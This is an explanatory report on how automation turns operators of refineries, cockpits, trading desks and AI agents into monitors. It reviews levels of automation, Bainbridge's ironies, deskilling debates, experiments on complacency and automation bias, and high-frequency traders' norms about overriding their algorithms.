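# How operators of autonomous systems become caretakers, and what keeps their power to override real

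## What operators do and what automation leaves them

An operator is the person responsible for a system while it runs, as distinct from the people who designed it. Examples include a control-room worker at a refinery, a trader who minds a trading algorithm, and a programmer who supervises an AI agent (a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks). Since the 1950s, machines have taken over more and more of the choices in such jobs. Engineers, psychologists and sociologists have studied what work this leaves for operators, and whether an operator who is nominally in charge can still overrule the machine.

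*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) sketches how computers changed the job of Thomas Lindstrom, an airline pilot. His airline had picked him for intelligence, strength and stamina, because flying used to require complex and varied decisions every minute. Now he monitors controls that make the flight decisions, and on a good flight he shouldn't have to do anything. He is bored, and he is angry that his employer expects him to "babysit a control panel" after such expensive training. The sketch simplifies, since pilots in 1981 still took off by hand, but the direction of the change is right.

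Lindstrom's new work is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits, watches an automatic system and steps in when needed. Sometimes the job shrinks to a caretaker role, in which the person monitors, maintains and repairs the system but decides little about what it should do. An override is a human act that stops, reverses or replaces a system's decision, as when Lindstrom disengages the autopilot and turns the aircraft himself. This report concerns autonomous systems, which select and carry out actions without a person deciding each one.

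### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of how much a machine decides comes from work on underwater robots. In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied ways to split the work between a person at the surface and a computer. A thesis project at their MIT laboratory shows the kind of split they had in mind. A mechanical arm could take a nut off a bolt by following a stored list of commands, and the operator could take control at any point by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

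Their scale has ten levels. The original table ran to three pages. Most people know the scale from a shorter version published in 2000, which the table below paraphrases.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses from the short list |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or decides otherwise |
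| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | Approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Can veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | May hear of it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for overriding. Nothing happens at level 5 without approval, so an inattentive operator delays the work, whereas at level 6 inattention does not prevent any action from going ahead. An approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action before an AI agent takes it, belongs at level 5. If the user switches the prompts off and reads a report of what the agent did, the arrangement is closer to level 7.

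The scale has well-known defects. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that Sheridan and Verplank meant it for a single decision, and that later researchers applied it to whole jobs. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues also question whether a higher number always means more power for the machine. At level 3 the person chooses, but if the computer has filtered the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were, the computer has made much of the choice. They also noticed that the description of level 6 has the computer informing the human in time to stop the action, but the accompanying list of functions contains no stop function.

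Shneiderman (2020) objects to the single scale from human control to machine autonomy and proposes two separate dimensions, so that a system can be high on both. That seems right for both mechanical arms and trading systems, since a machine can do nearly everything and still have a working stop button. The levels of automation are still useful for describing what an interface permits an operator to do, but they don't show whether the operator is able to do it.

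### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that ability tends to disappear. Her short paper deals mainly with chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from flight decks.

Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to get rid of them. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble in a running plant, though she concedes that people who have collected figures on this are reluctant to publish them. The operator is also left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The resulting job may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to helping anyone do them.

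Automation usually leaves the operator to monitor the system and, when it fails, to take control or call someone more experienced.

Controlling a plant by hand takes practice. An experienced operator brings it smoothly to a new output level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again, and will find it hard to tell whether a swinging gauge is due to a fault in the plant or to his own clumsy correction. He also takes over when something has probably already gone wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual.

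Operators also need to know how the plant behaves. They learn this by acting and seeing the results, and can recall it quickly only if they use it often. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an alarm goes off after a quiet night, the operator of an automated plant has had no such preparation and has to act on very little information or lose time finding out more.

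Bainbridge thinks monitoring suits people no better than takeover does. Vigilance research going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Later experiments have measured how much less people check a machine when it is reliable. Because people watch poorly, designers install alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system is broken. Managers make operators keep a log, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also conceal a fault by compensating for a drifting variable until the drift is beyond control.

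Bainbridge finally argues that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator does: faster, on more variables and by more exact criteria. For the same reason, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make a decision, the operator has no clear basis for approving one.

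"Impossible" is too strong as a general verdict, because a person who can't reproduce a calculation can often see that its result is absurd. Some of the studies Bainbridge reviews also favour automation. In a cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot, and pilots in an emergency reported more planning ahead when the autopilot was flying, presumably because they had time to think. Her argument is strongest for decisions that come fast, are usually good and are hard to judge by their results, as in much algorithmic trading and machine-written code.

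She therefore recommends that a plant shut itself down if stopping it is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic too. If no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must work by methods and at a speed that person can follow, even when this is less efficient. Operators also need regular practice, at the controls or on a simulator. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice in their ordinary work.

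### The night shift, status and pay

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She doesn't name the plant or say how often this happened, so it is only an anecdote, but it is telling that the operators preferred to do work that a machine could do for them.

She took the story as a sign of how much skill matters to the person who has it. An operator with the skill knows that he can take over. Without it, she wrote, the job is one of the worst types, because it is very boring and very responsible but gives no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility demands. Skill is also a large part of a worker's status, inside and outside the plant. So operators whose work has shrunk to monitoring insist on high pay as the remaining symbol of a status that,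 in her view, their work no longer justifies. But if operators still have to rescue the plant on its worst day, employers may be paying them for that rather than for monitoring.

Automation need not have these effects. Bainbridge summarises a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues, in which operators had less stress and better health when the process was easy to control, whether by hand or through adequate automatic equipment. They felt a stronger sense of achievement when the work offered a rich pattern of activities. These are correlations, but they suggest that job design matters a good deal.

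### Braverman and Zuboff

Sociologists had been arguing about the same jobs for different reasons. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman argued that the new machinery all takes control away from the worker and gives it to a device that management controls from outside. Much of his evidence came from James Bright of Harvard Business School, who had studied thirteen highly automated production systems in the 1950s. Bright found that skill rises as workers move from hand tools to power tools they guide themselves, then falls with further automation. At the most automatic machines, the operator becomes "a sort of watchman, a monitor, a helper". Bright was writing for managers and did not oppose automation, which makes his evidence for Braverman's argument more credible.

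Managers and operators did not always agree on how much skill the work took. Braverman quotes an oil refinery executive who called his operators "only watchmen", and a chemical operator who was furious that his supervisor rated the job as if chimps could do it and insisted that "it takes skill to be an operator". Braverman himself thought the job took little skill. He asked whether reading a dial is any harder than telling the time, and noted that in 1971 the top class of American chemical operators earned less on average than the lowest class of maintenance mechanics. At one coal-tar distillery, new equipment had cut the time needed to train a good distiller from about six months to three weeks.

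Those figures show what employers recognised and what a normal day required, but not what was required on bad days, when Bainbridge argues the skill matters most. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that Braverman thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily pushes workers into ever more menial tasks, though people attribute that view to him. The usual word for that process is deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that exercised it.

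Zuboff's early fieldwork closely fits Braverman's account. Gerry Alvarez had collected debts for a chain of discount stores for more than ten years and took pride in knowing his accounts. Then a computer began assigning him so many accounts at random that he couldn't get to know any of them. He began entering work he had not done so that his supervisors would leave him alone. The firm's managers explained that they had tried to put the brains of Bill Smith, who had run collections for thirty years, into the computer. Zuboff argued that once a choice has become a rule in a program, the person at the screen is no longer quite making a decision.

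Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* argued that automation can demand new skills of workers, a possibility that Braverman's account had left little room for. As Burton-Jones reconstructs the book's theory in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, pulp-mill workers who used to judge the pulp by feel and smell had to learn to understand the process from patterns of data on a screen. Zuboff called this demanding ability "intellective skill". A computer that automates a process also records it, and workers who study the records can come to understand the process better than their managers do. Some managers find this threatening, and restrict what workers may learn or use the records to monitor them. The Los Angeles Times' 1988 review of the book reports that Zuboff expected surveillance to prevail in the short term.

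Braverman and Zuboff disagree more about employers than about machines. Braverman also thought that a small group of workers with engineering knowledge could run an automatic factory, and he blamed capitalism for preventing it. Zuboff thought that managers could choose otherwise and that competition might force them to. On either view, an operator may understand a system very well but have no say over it.

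### Formal and usable authority

An operator has formal override authority when a rule, contract or interface grants permission to override, as a line in a procedure manual or a stop button does. Override authority is usable when its holder can notice the need, judge the case, act in time and do so without being penalised. These four conditions are a working test for the cases that follow, not an established standard.

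Bainbridge's paper gives most of the reasons why an operator might fail the first three conditions. An operator who has watched nothing happen for hours is likely to miss a fault. They can't judge a decision without knowing the process and its current state, and a ten-second veto window is useless if they need five minutes to work out what is going on. An operator must meet all four conditions to be able to overrule the machine.

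The plant with the unruly night shift shows why the fourth condition is needed. Its operators could evidently run the process by hand, and the switch was within reach. They used it when no manager was there. They may have been wrong to do so, since the automatic controller may well have made a better product, but the test is whether a person is able to override, regardless of whether a particular override is wise.

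The claim that operators come to see themselves as caretakers rather than decision-makers is a hypothesis that the older literature only partly supports. There is decent evidence that many jobs came to consist of watching, but much less that the people in them accepted the role. Managers and a business-school researcher used the word "watchman", but the chemical operator rejected it, and the night shift took back control of its plant. At a bank that Zuboff studied, none of the twenty credit analysts had used a new system for routine calculations six months after it was installed. One of them asked, "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" But the analysts, like Lindstrom and Alvarez, had learned the work before the machine arrived. Someone who starts out in an automated control room has no earlier job to miss, and might accept the caretaker's role without seeing it as a loss.

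## Experiments on people who watch reliable machines

An operator can't overrule a decision without noticing that it is wrong. Bainbridge expected operators to be bad at this, but in the vigilance research she relied on, people watched for rare signals without a machine doing the same job. From the late 1980s, psychologists had people monitor fallible machines in the laboratory and counted how many failures they caught. They were looking for automation complacency, which means checking an automatic system less often than its failures warrant, so that some go unnoticed.

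### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the experiment that most later work goes back to. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in half-hour sessions. In the main condition they did three tasks at once: holding a moving target in the centre of a display, keeping fuel tanks at the right level, and watching engine gauges for malfunctions. A program did most of the engine watching, and participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

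The program detected about 88% of malfunctions at its high setting and little more than half at its low setting. The setting stayed the same for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

Participants whose program had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose program kept switching between two reliability levels detected 82%. The gap opened after about 20 minutes, so people were not complacent from the start. A difference in average reliability doesn't explain the gap either, since a program that alternates between two settings averages about midway between them. The most likely explanation is that people have more reason to watch a program whose reliability keeps changing than one that has behaved the same way for 20 minutes.

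The researchers then took away the tracking and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people caught nearly all of the failures, whether or not the reliability was constant. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people with three tasks missed them because they were attending to the other two. This is a problem for employers, who usually automate a task so that the operator can do something else.

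Failures in this experiment were also much more common than in a real aircraft. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman cut them to one in a half-hour session. Many of the people who had other tasks to do missed it, and they missed it more often when it came late in the session than early. This is closer to the conditions in a control room, though real machines there fail far less often than every half-hour.

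A 1999 driving-simulator experiment tested whether people would step in when automation failed. Twenty people drove a normal car and a car that controlled its own speed within a platoon. At one point the automation failed, and the driver had to take over or end up 10 centimetres behind the car in front. Only half took over. Drivers were less physiologically aroused in the automated car and reported less mental effort, which fits the complacency account. But they also rated the emergency as the riskiest part of the test, so some of those who did nothing may have noticed the problem and expected the car to deal with it, which defeats an override as much as not noticing does.

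### An experiment that found no effect

Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency four years before Parasuraman and colleagues published, and did not find it (*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 1989). They worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning to gradually turn air traffic controllers into monitors of a largely computer-controlled system.

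The researchers sat forty students in front of a mock radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a small label giving its altitude and speed. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing the labels. They also had to spot labels in which three Xs had replaced the altitude. Half of the students had a computer aid that alerted them to aircraft at the same altitude. The researchers warned these students that the aid would miss a few, and programmed it to miss two: one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

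The students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed. Students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. The only significant difference came at the beginning, when students with the aid took 28 seconds on average to find the missed conflict and the others took 14. By the end, the times were 26 and 24 seconds. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the aid would make people less alert, and increasingly so as the session went on.

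Thackray and Touchstone thought motivation might explain this. Their instructions had made backing up the computer an important part of the job, and in their experience students took these simulations quite seriously. The two groups also reported similar effort and attentiveness.

The single-task result of Parasuraman and colleagues suggests a better explanation: nothing drew the students' eyes away. Everything they had to find was in the labels of the same sixteen aircraft. They had no aid for finding the Xs, so they had to keep scanning the labels where a missed conflict would appear.

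The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Every miss came in the last half-hour, so the comparison at that point is 15 out of 20 people against 16 out of 20. The slow response to the first failure matters too, because fourteen extra seconds would make an override useless in a system that acts within seconds, even if they matter little when two aircraft are minutes apart.

### How many failures get through

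A low detection rate does not mean that a more reliable machine is more dangerous. The number of failures that get past both the machine and the person is

missed failures = events × failure rate × (1 − detection rate)

where the failure rate is the share of events that the machine gets wrong, and the detection rate is the share of those failures that the person catches. At 88% reliability, 1,000 malfunctions leave 120 for the person to find. Someone who catches 33% of them lets about 80 through, and someone who catches 82% lets about 22 through.

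Suppose a firm replaces its system with a better one, and its operators respond by paying less attention. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Old system | Slightly better system | Much better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Failures | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Missed failures | 200 | 280 | 70 |

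When detection falls from 80% to 30%, the chance that any one failure gets through rises from 20% to 70%, or 3.5 times. The number of missed failures therefore rises unless the failure rate falls by a factor of more than 3.5. The slightly better system cuts failures by a factor of only 2.5, so the firm misses more of them than before, while it misses fewer with the much better system, which fails a tenth as often as the old one. Any system that fails less than a fifth as often as the old one would let fewer failures through even if nobody watched it.

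The formula leaves out how bad each failure is, and rare failures may well be the worst. Firms also tend to give a reliable system more work. If the much better system handles 100,000 events instead of 10,000, it produces 700 missed failures.

A firm that cares about total losses will reasonably look at the bottom row. But operators can use their authority to override only if they notice when something needs overriding, and the detection rate is the chance that they do. The much better system makes the firm safer but also makes the operator less able to overrule it. Much of the argument over human oversight comes from people looking at different rows of this table.

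### Following bad advice

Automation bias is a related problem, in which a person follows a system's wrong advice (a commission error) or fails to act because the system gave no advice (an omission error).

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both in eighty students using another flight simulation. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

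Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain this. The students underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. The aid did help overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

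After the session, Skitka asked the students with the aid whether it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly had made more errors of both kinds. This has some bearing on the claim that operators come to see themselves as caretakers, because a student who thinks the watching is the aid's job has already given up part of the decision. But it is only a correlation, and the students may have been making excuses for errors they had already made.

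In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried some obvious remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some were told they must verify whatever the aid told them, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid. None of this reduced errors of either kind. Only explaining beforehand that people over-rely on such aids, and how, made a difference. Students who heard this explanation followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but they still missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

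An approval prompt is quite similar to Skitka's "Verify" label, since both appear beside every action and call for a check. Unlike the label, the prompt stops the machine until the person answers, but it does not obviously make the person look.

### Attention, experts and practice

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the way people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks has limited attention and can sensibly give less of it to a machine that has been working well. Because the machine is reliable, usually nothing bad happens, so the person learns that it was safe to look away, does it more often, and becomes careless.

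The same account applies when a machine gives bad advice. Some people who follow the advice never look at the information that contradicts it. Others look at that information but don't take it in, which would explain why Skitka's students could follow a wrong instruction with the correct reading in front of them.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review reports that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, as it did Skitka's pairs. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, perhaps because more hours with a reliable machine mostly provide more evidence that it is reliable. Practice that includes planted test failures is different, and is discussed later. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though Skitka's training did reduce one kind of error by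 about a third.

Later work has looked at how the harm depends on what the machine does. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Wickens, Onnasch and other colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. More automation was also weakly associated with poorer awareness of the situation.

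In one of his experiments, people steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line. Everything worked during training and the first six trials. On the seventh, the researchers entered wrong coordinates, so that the line led the arm into a table, and disabled the collision warning. The autopilot gave the best results on the normal trials but the worst on the seventh. The guidance line also improved performance on the normal trials, and barely reduced it when the line was wrong.

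This suggests that people are better able to catch a machine's mistakes when it only supplies information than when it also acts on it. But people can also do better when the machine acts. In a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience, which Wickens also describes, an aid gave perfect advice on avoiding collisions for several rounds, then sent an aircraft towards another one. Performance dropped on that first failure, but much less among participants who also had a side-view display of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them see what the advice would do.

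### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Some researchers think that "complacency" explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that scientists have adopted without much examination. They object that it replaces one vague label with another instead of breaking the problem down into things one can measure, that nobody can prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. An investigator who finds that a pilot overlooked a gauge can always call the pilot complacent, but this only restates the oversight and adds blame.

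This criticism is largely right about accident reports but weaker against the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues compared detection rates under conditions they had set in advance, and the difference between 33% and 82% needs explaining whether or not one uses the word. The idea can also fail a test, as it did in 1989 when Thackray and Touchstone made a prediction from it that proved wrong. Researchers later explained that result by the role of competing tasks. The explanation came after the fact, but experimenters can test it by adding or removing those tasks, and when Parasuraman and colleagues removed them, the effect disappeared.

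Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more difficult objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, and so will miss some failures even when dividing attention perfectly. A miss therefore doesn't show complacency. To show it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and find that they checked less often.

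Suppose, for example, that checking one decision costs $1 of an operator's time and always reveals any mistake, and that each missed mistake costs $50. Checking then pays only if more than one decision in fifty is wrong. If the machine errs once in a hundred decisions, checking all hundred costs $100 and prevents a $50 loss, so an operator who ignores the machine is doing the right thing.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried to meet this objection in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They had people diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system with a computer's help, and worked out beforehand which readings a person would need to see to verify each diagnosis. People looked at fewer readings than they needed. Measuring checking directly, and not just its results, is an improvement, but full verification is the right standard only if a mistake is serious enough to justify it. *A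 Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* measures how efficiently people divide their attention, and its results on earlier data are mixed. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less so.

Moray and Inagaki seem right that many experiments have shown people missing failures without showing that those people were at fault. It is harder to believe that ideal checking produced both the 33% and the 82% detection rates, though people do have some reason to check a machine more often when they can't predict it. The right rate of checking also depends on whose interests are counted. If checking takes up an operator's time and the operator never hears about the mistakes that get through, the rate that is best for the operator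 may be far too low for everyone else.

But the dispute over fault matters less for override than it might seem, because a person who sensibly checks one decision in fifty still can't overrule a mistake in the other forty-nine.

### People checking the output of AI

Most of these experiments used gauges and radar screens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with modern AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. Complacency about very rare failures has been tested less outside programming, where a study of 1,053 testers looked at approval prompts.

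*Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined how 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested for data. The experiment varied how often the suggestions were wrong, whether participants had to correct the ones they rejected, and whether accurate work earned more pay. Participants revised fewer suggestions when they had to supply the correction. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI were also less likely to correct its mistakes. The effect of effort is easy to overlook in an office, where approving something usually takes one click and rejecting it means doing the work or explaining why.

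Much of the other evidence comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* summarises a randomised study that found significant automation bias among physicians who used a modern language model to diagnose. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that showing them the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more. This is a reason not to read too much into the air traffic display, which showed controllers the facts rather than the machine's reasons.

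The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, counted four studies that found no automation bias, against nine that did. In five of the nine, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on something like their real job, and the three studies of such experts that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check properly.

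That is plausible for people paid by the task, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Expertise helped a good deal, but wrong advice still cut the very experienced radiologists' accuracy by almost half, even though they were reading the kind of image they read at work.

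An experiment can't reproduce everything about a clinic, where a radiologist knows the product's record and a mistake harms a patient. The only real-world trial among these recent studies, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is more reassuring. Some specialists received a chatbot's report on a patient before the consultation and others did not. A statistical classifier could barely do better than chance at telling the two groups' notes apart, though the notes should have differed if specialists had been copying the chatbot. The notes also showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is decent evidence that the doctors did not simply defer to the chatbot. It is less informative about whether they would have caught its mistakes, because the comparison did not depend on the chatbot being wrong.

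Another problem is that the error rates in the laboratory are unrealistically high. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and a hospital would soon stop using a product that erred that often. If the findings of 1993 and 1996 carry over, people will check a system that errs once in a thousand cases much less carefully than these radiologists checked theirs. This is hard to test, because each person would have to review about ten thousand cases to encounter ten such errors.

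## High-frequency traders who train themselves not to intervene

High-frequency traders run computers that can make thousands of trades a minute, usually for a tiny profit on each. The experiments asked people to catch a machine's mistakes, but many of these traders believe that a good trader mostly leaves the machine alone. Sociologists have interviewed and watched them for more than a decade, so high-frequency trading is a good case for testing whether people who supervise an autonomous system become its caretakers.

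### From the pit to the microsecond

For much of the twentieth century, traders in many markets stood in a pit on the floor of an exchange and shouted their bids. They both chose their trades and carried them out. *Automation and Affect*, the sociologist Seyfert's chapter in the 2018 collection *Affect in Relation*, dates the first electronic trading platform to 1969. Traders at screens could type orders instead of shouting them, but at first they still decided what to buy. Some who had moved from the floor missed the noise and used software that played the sound of people shuffling around and occasionally yelling.

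Algorithms then took over the choosing. Seyfert dates automated trading to the founding of the company Automated Trading Desk in 1989. By 2010, according to MacKenzie (2015), most participants in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system were algorithms, though some people still entered orders with a keyboard and mouse. According to the magazine Limn, the US securities market had about 5 million trades and quotes a day in 2000, and by late 2012 it could have as many in one second.

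*Organizational Ignorance* (Lange, 2016) explains how a firm makes money from speed. When the price of a US Treasury bond moves in New York, the price of the matching future in Chicago almost always follows. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.) An ordinary connection carries the news between the two cities in 13 milliseconds. Microwave links do it in about 8, so a firm that has them can buy the future before its price has moved. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a light, long enough for the microwave signal to make the trip 25 times. These traders earn two or three cents per contract on average, so they need to trade roughly 400,000 contracts to make $10,000.

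This is about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then reports. Each trade is over before it appears on the screen, so nobody can veto it.

But people wrote the rules that the early algorithms followed. ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* describes the usual procedure: a trader studies the market and thinks of a strategy, and programmers turn it into code of the form "if this happens, do that". The algorithm might buy a share when demand for it suddenly rises, then sell it seconds later if the price has gone up. People at the firm also go on making decisions while the algorithm runs:

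- They choose which strategies to run, and in which markets.
- They set risk limits, such as how much an algorithm may order or lose.
- They adjust parameters, the numbers inside a rule. One is the spread, the gap between the price at which the algorithm offers to buy and the price at which it offers to sell.
- They decide when to start. On 6 March 2015 the US government published its jobs figures about a minute late, and an algorithm that took their arrival for granted could have started trading on false assumptions.
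- They decide when to switch a strategy off.

Traders therefore now use their judgement to set parameters instead of to decide on each trade. A floor trader who feared bad news could turn down the next trade, while a trader with an algorithm widens the spread on every offer it makes until someone changes the setting back. Because that one decision replaces thousands, a mistake in it is repeated thousands of times.

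Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra asked fourteen senior executives in late 2011 about their firms' practices for *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (2012). They learned that firms stop an algorithm when the market no longer fits the model behind it or when price data start arriving late. Late data are easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell whether the market has stopped fitting the model or the model is only performing badly for a short time.

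### Why traders leave the algorithm alone

For *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*, Borch and Lange (2017) interviewed high-frequency traders, observed them at work, and read the profession's how-to manuals. They found that traders struggle to stop their emotions from interfering with their algorithms, and discipline themselves to curb their attachment. Seyfert reads the study as describing an ideal trader who trusts the algorithm and resists the urge to intervene. This amounts to a professional norm of leaving the algorithm alone. On this view, the main danger is that a trader will meddle with a working strategy out of fear or excitement.

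In the laboratory, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people with several tasks paid too little attention to a reliable machine. These traders expect nearly the opposite problem, and discipline themselves so that they don't interfere too much.

The norm against intervening follows from the usual argument for automated trading, which is that it removes emotion. A trader who automated for this reason and then overrules the algorithm out of fear is again trading on emotion. A German trader told Seyfert that the euphoria over internet shares in the 1990s had made him look for a more systematic way to trade. One supplier of trading systems advertised that algorithmic trading "eliminates the emotion that can commonly occur in trading".

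There is also an arithmetical argument for patience. Some strategies lose a little in normal times and make it all back, and more, in rare events. Suppose that a strategy loses $1,000 on 95% of days and gains $30,000 on the other 5%, with each day independent of the last. (These numbers are invented.) Its average profit over 100 days is

5 × $30,000 − 95 × $1,000 = $55,000

But the chance that the first ten days all lose money is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A trader who gives up after ten straight losses will probably abandon this profitable strategy within two weeks.

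But a broken strategy looks the same at first. If competitors have copied the idea and the big gains will never come again, the first ten days also bring ten losses. A sound strategy has about a one in twenty chance of starting with 59 losing days, so a trader who goes only by results, and wants evidence that strong before stopping, has to wait almost three months. To decide sooner, he needs other evidence, such as news that explains why the market is behaving differently. The norm against intervening is a reasonable defence against panic, but it doesn't help a trader tell panic from justified worry.

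This training may also make it harder for traders to override their algorithms. They have formal authority to do so, but a trader who has learned to regard an override as a lapse of discipline will think less of himself for using it. He might therefore hesitate when he should act, even if his employer would not punish him. Whether overrides improve results on average is a separate question, and there is evidence on it from other workplaces.

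### Traders who keep stepping in

Interviews and manuals are better evidence of what traders think they ought to do than of what happens at the trading desk, where Seyfert found something quite different. Between 2014 and 2016, he visited 25 companies in Europe, North America and Asia and talked to about 50 people. He concluded that automated trading needs continuous supervision and regular intervention by highly trained staff. He found only one system that ran with little or no supervision, and it traded in a slow market.

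Most of the firms traded in both Europe and North America and kept the desk staffed for thirteen hours a day. In the most tightly organised cases, traders worked in three consecutive shifts, and nobody could go to lunch or the toilet without a replacement. When one of Seyfert's interviews ran into a lunch break, the traders waiting for their own breaks became increasingly irritated.

Traders did some of their supervision by ear. A doorbell might mean a small trade, a steam engine a large one, and a siren an order that the algorithm had cancelled immediately. One firm used animal noises until its traders complained that they felt they were in a zoo. During an interview, a sound signalled a sale of about 1,500 lots, and the head of trading jumped up to check with the person at the screen. Sound is a sensible way to alert someone who is looking at something else, but it works only for events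 that somebody thought to give a sound.

The traders could step in in several ways. One said that if a takeover rumour was affecting a share, he would widen his spreads and look for more information, and as a last resort stop quoting prices. A trader might also raise the limit on the number of orders if he thought it would be profitable. But he might not be allowed to override certain protective functions, some of which the exchanges also monitor.

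Traders also stepped in to make money. Some placed orders by hand when the market offered more volume than the algorithm was taking. One argued against automating everything because a firm that did so would miss the rare event that could put it out of business. He added that such events also offer many opportunities because everybody else is panicking. He thought models were very useful for the standard 95% of cases, but doubted that automating the last 1% was worth 80% of his time.

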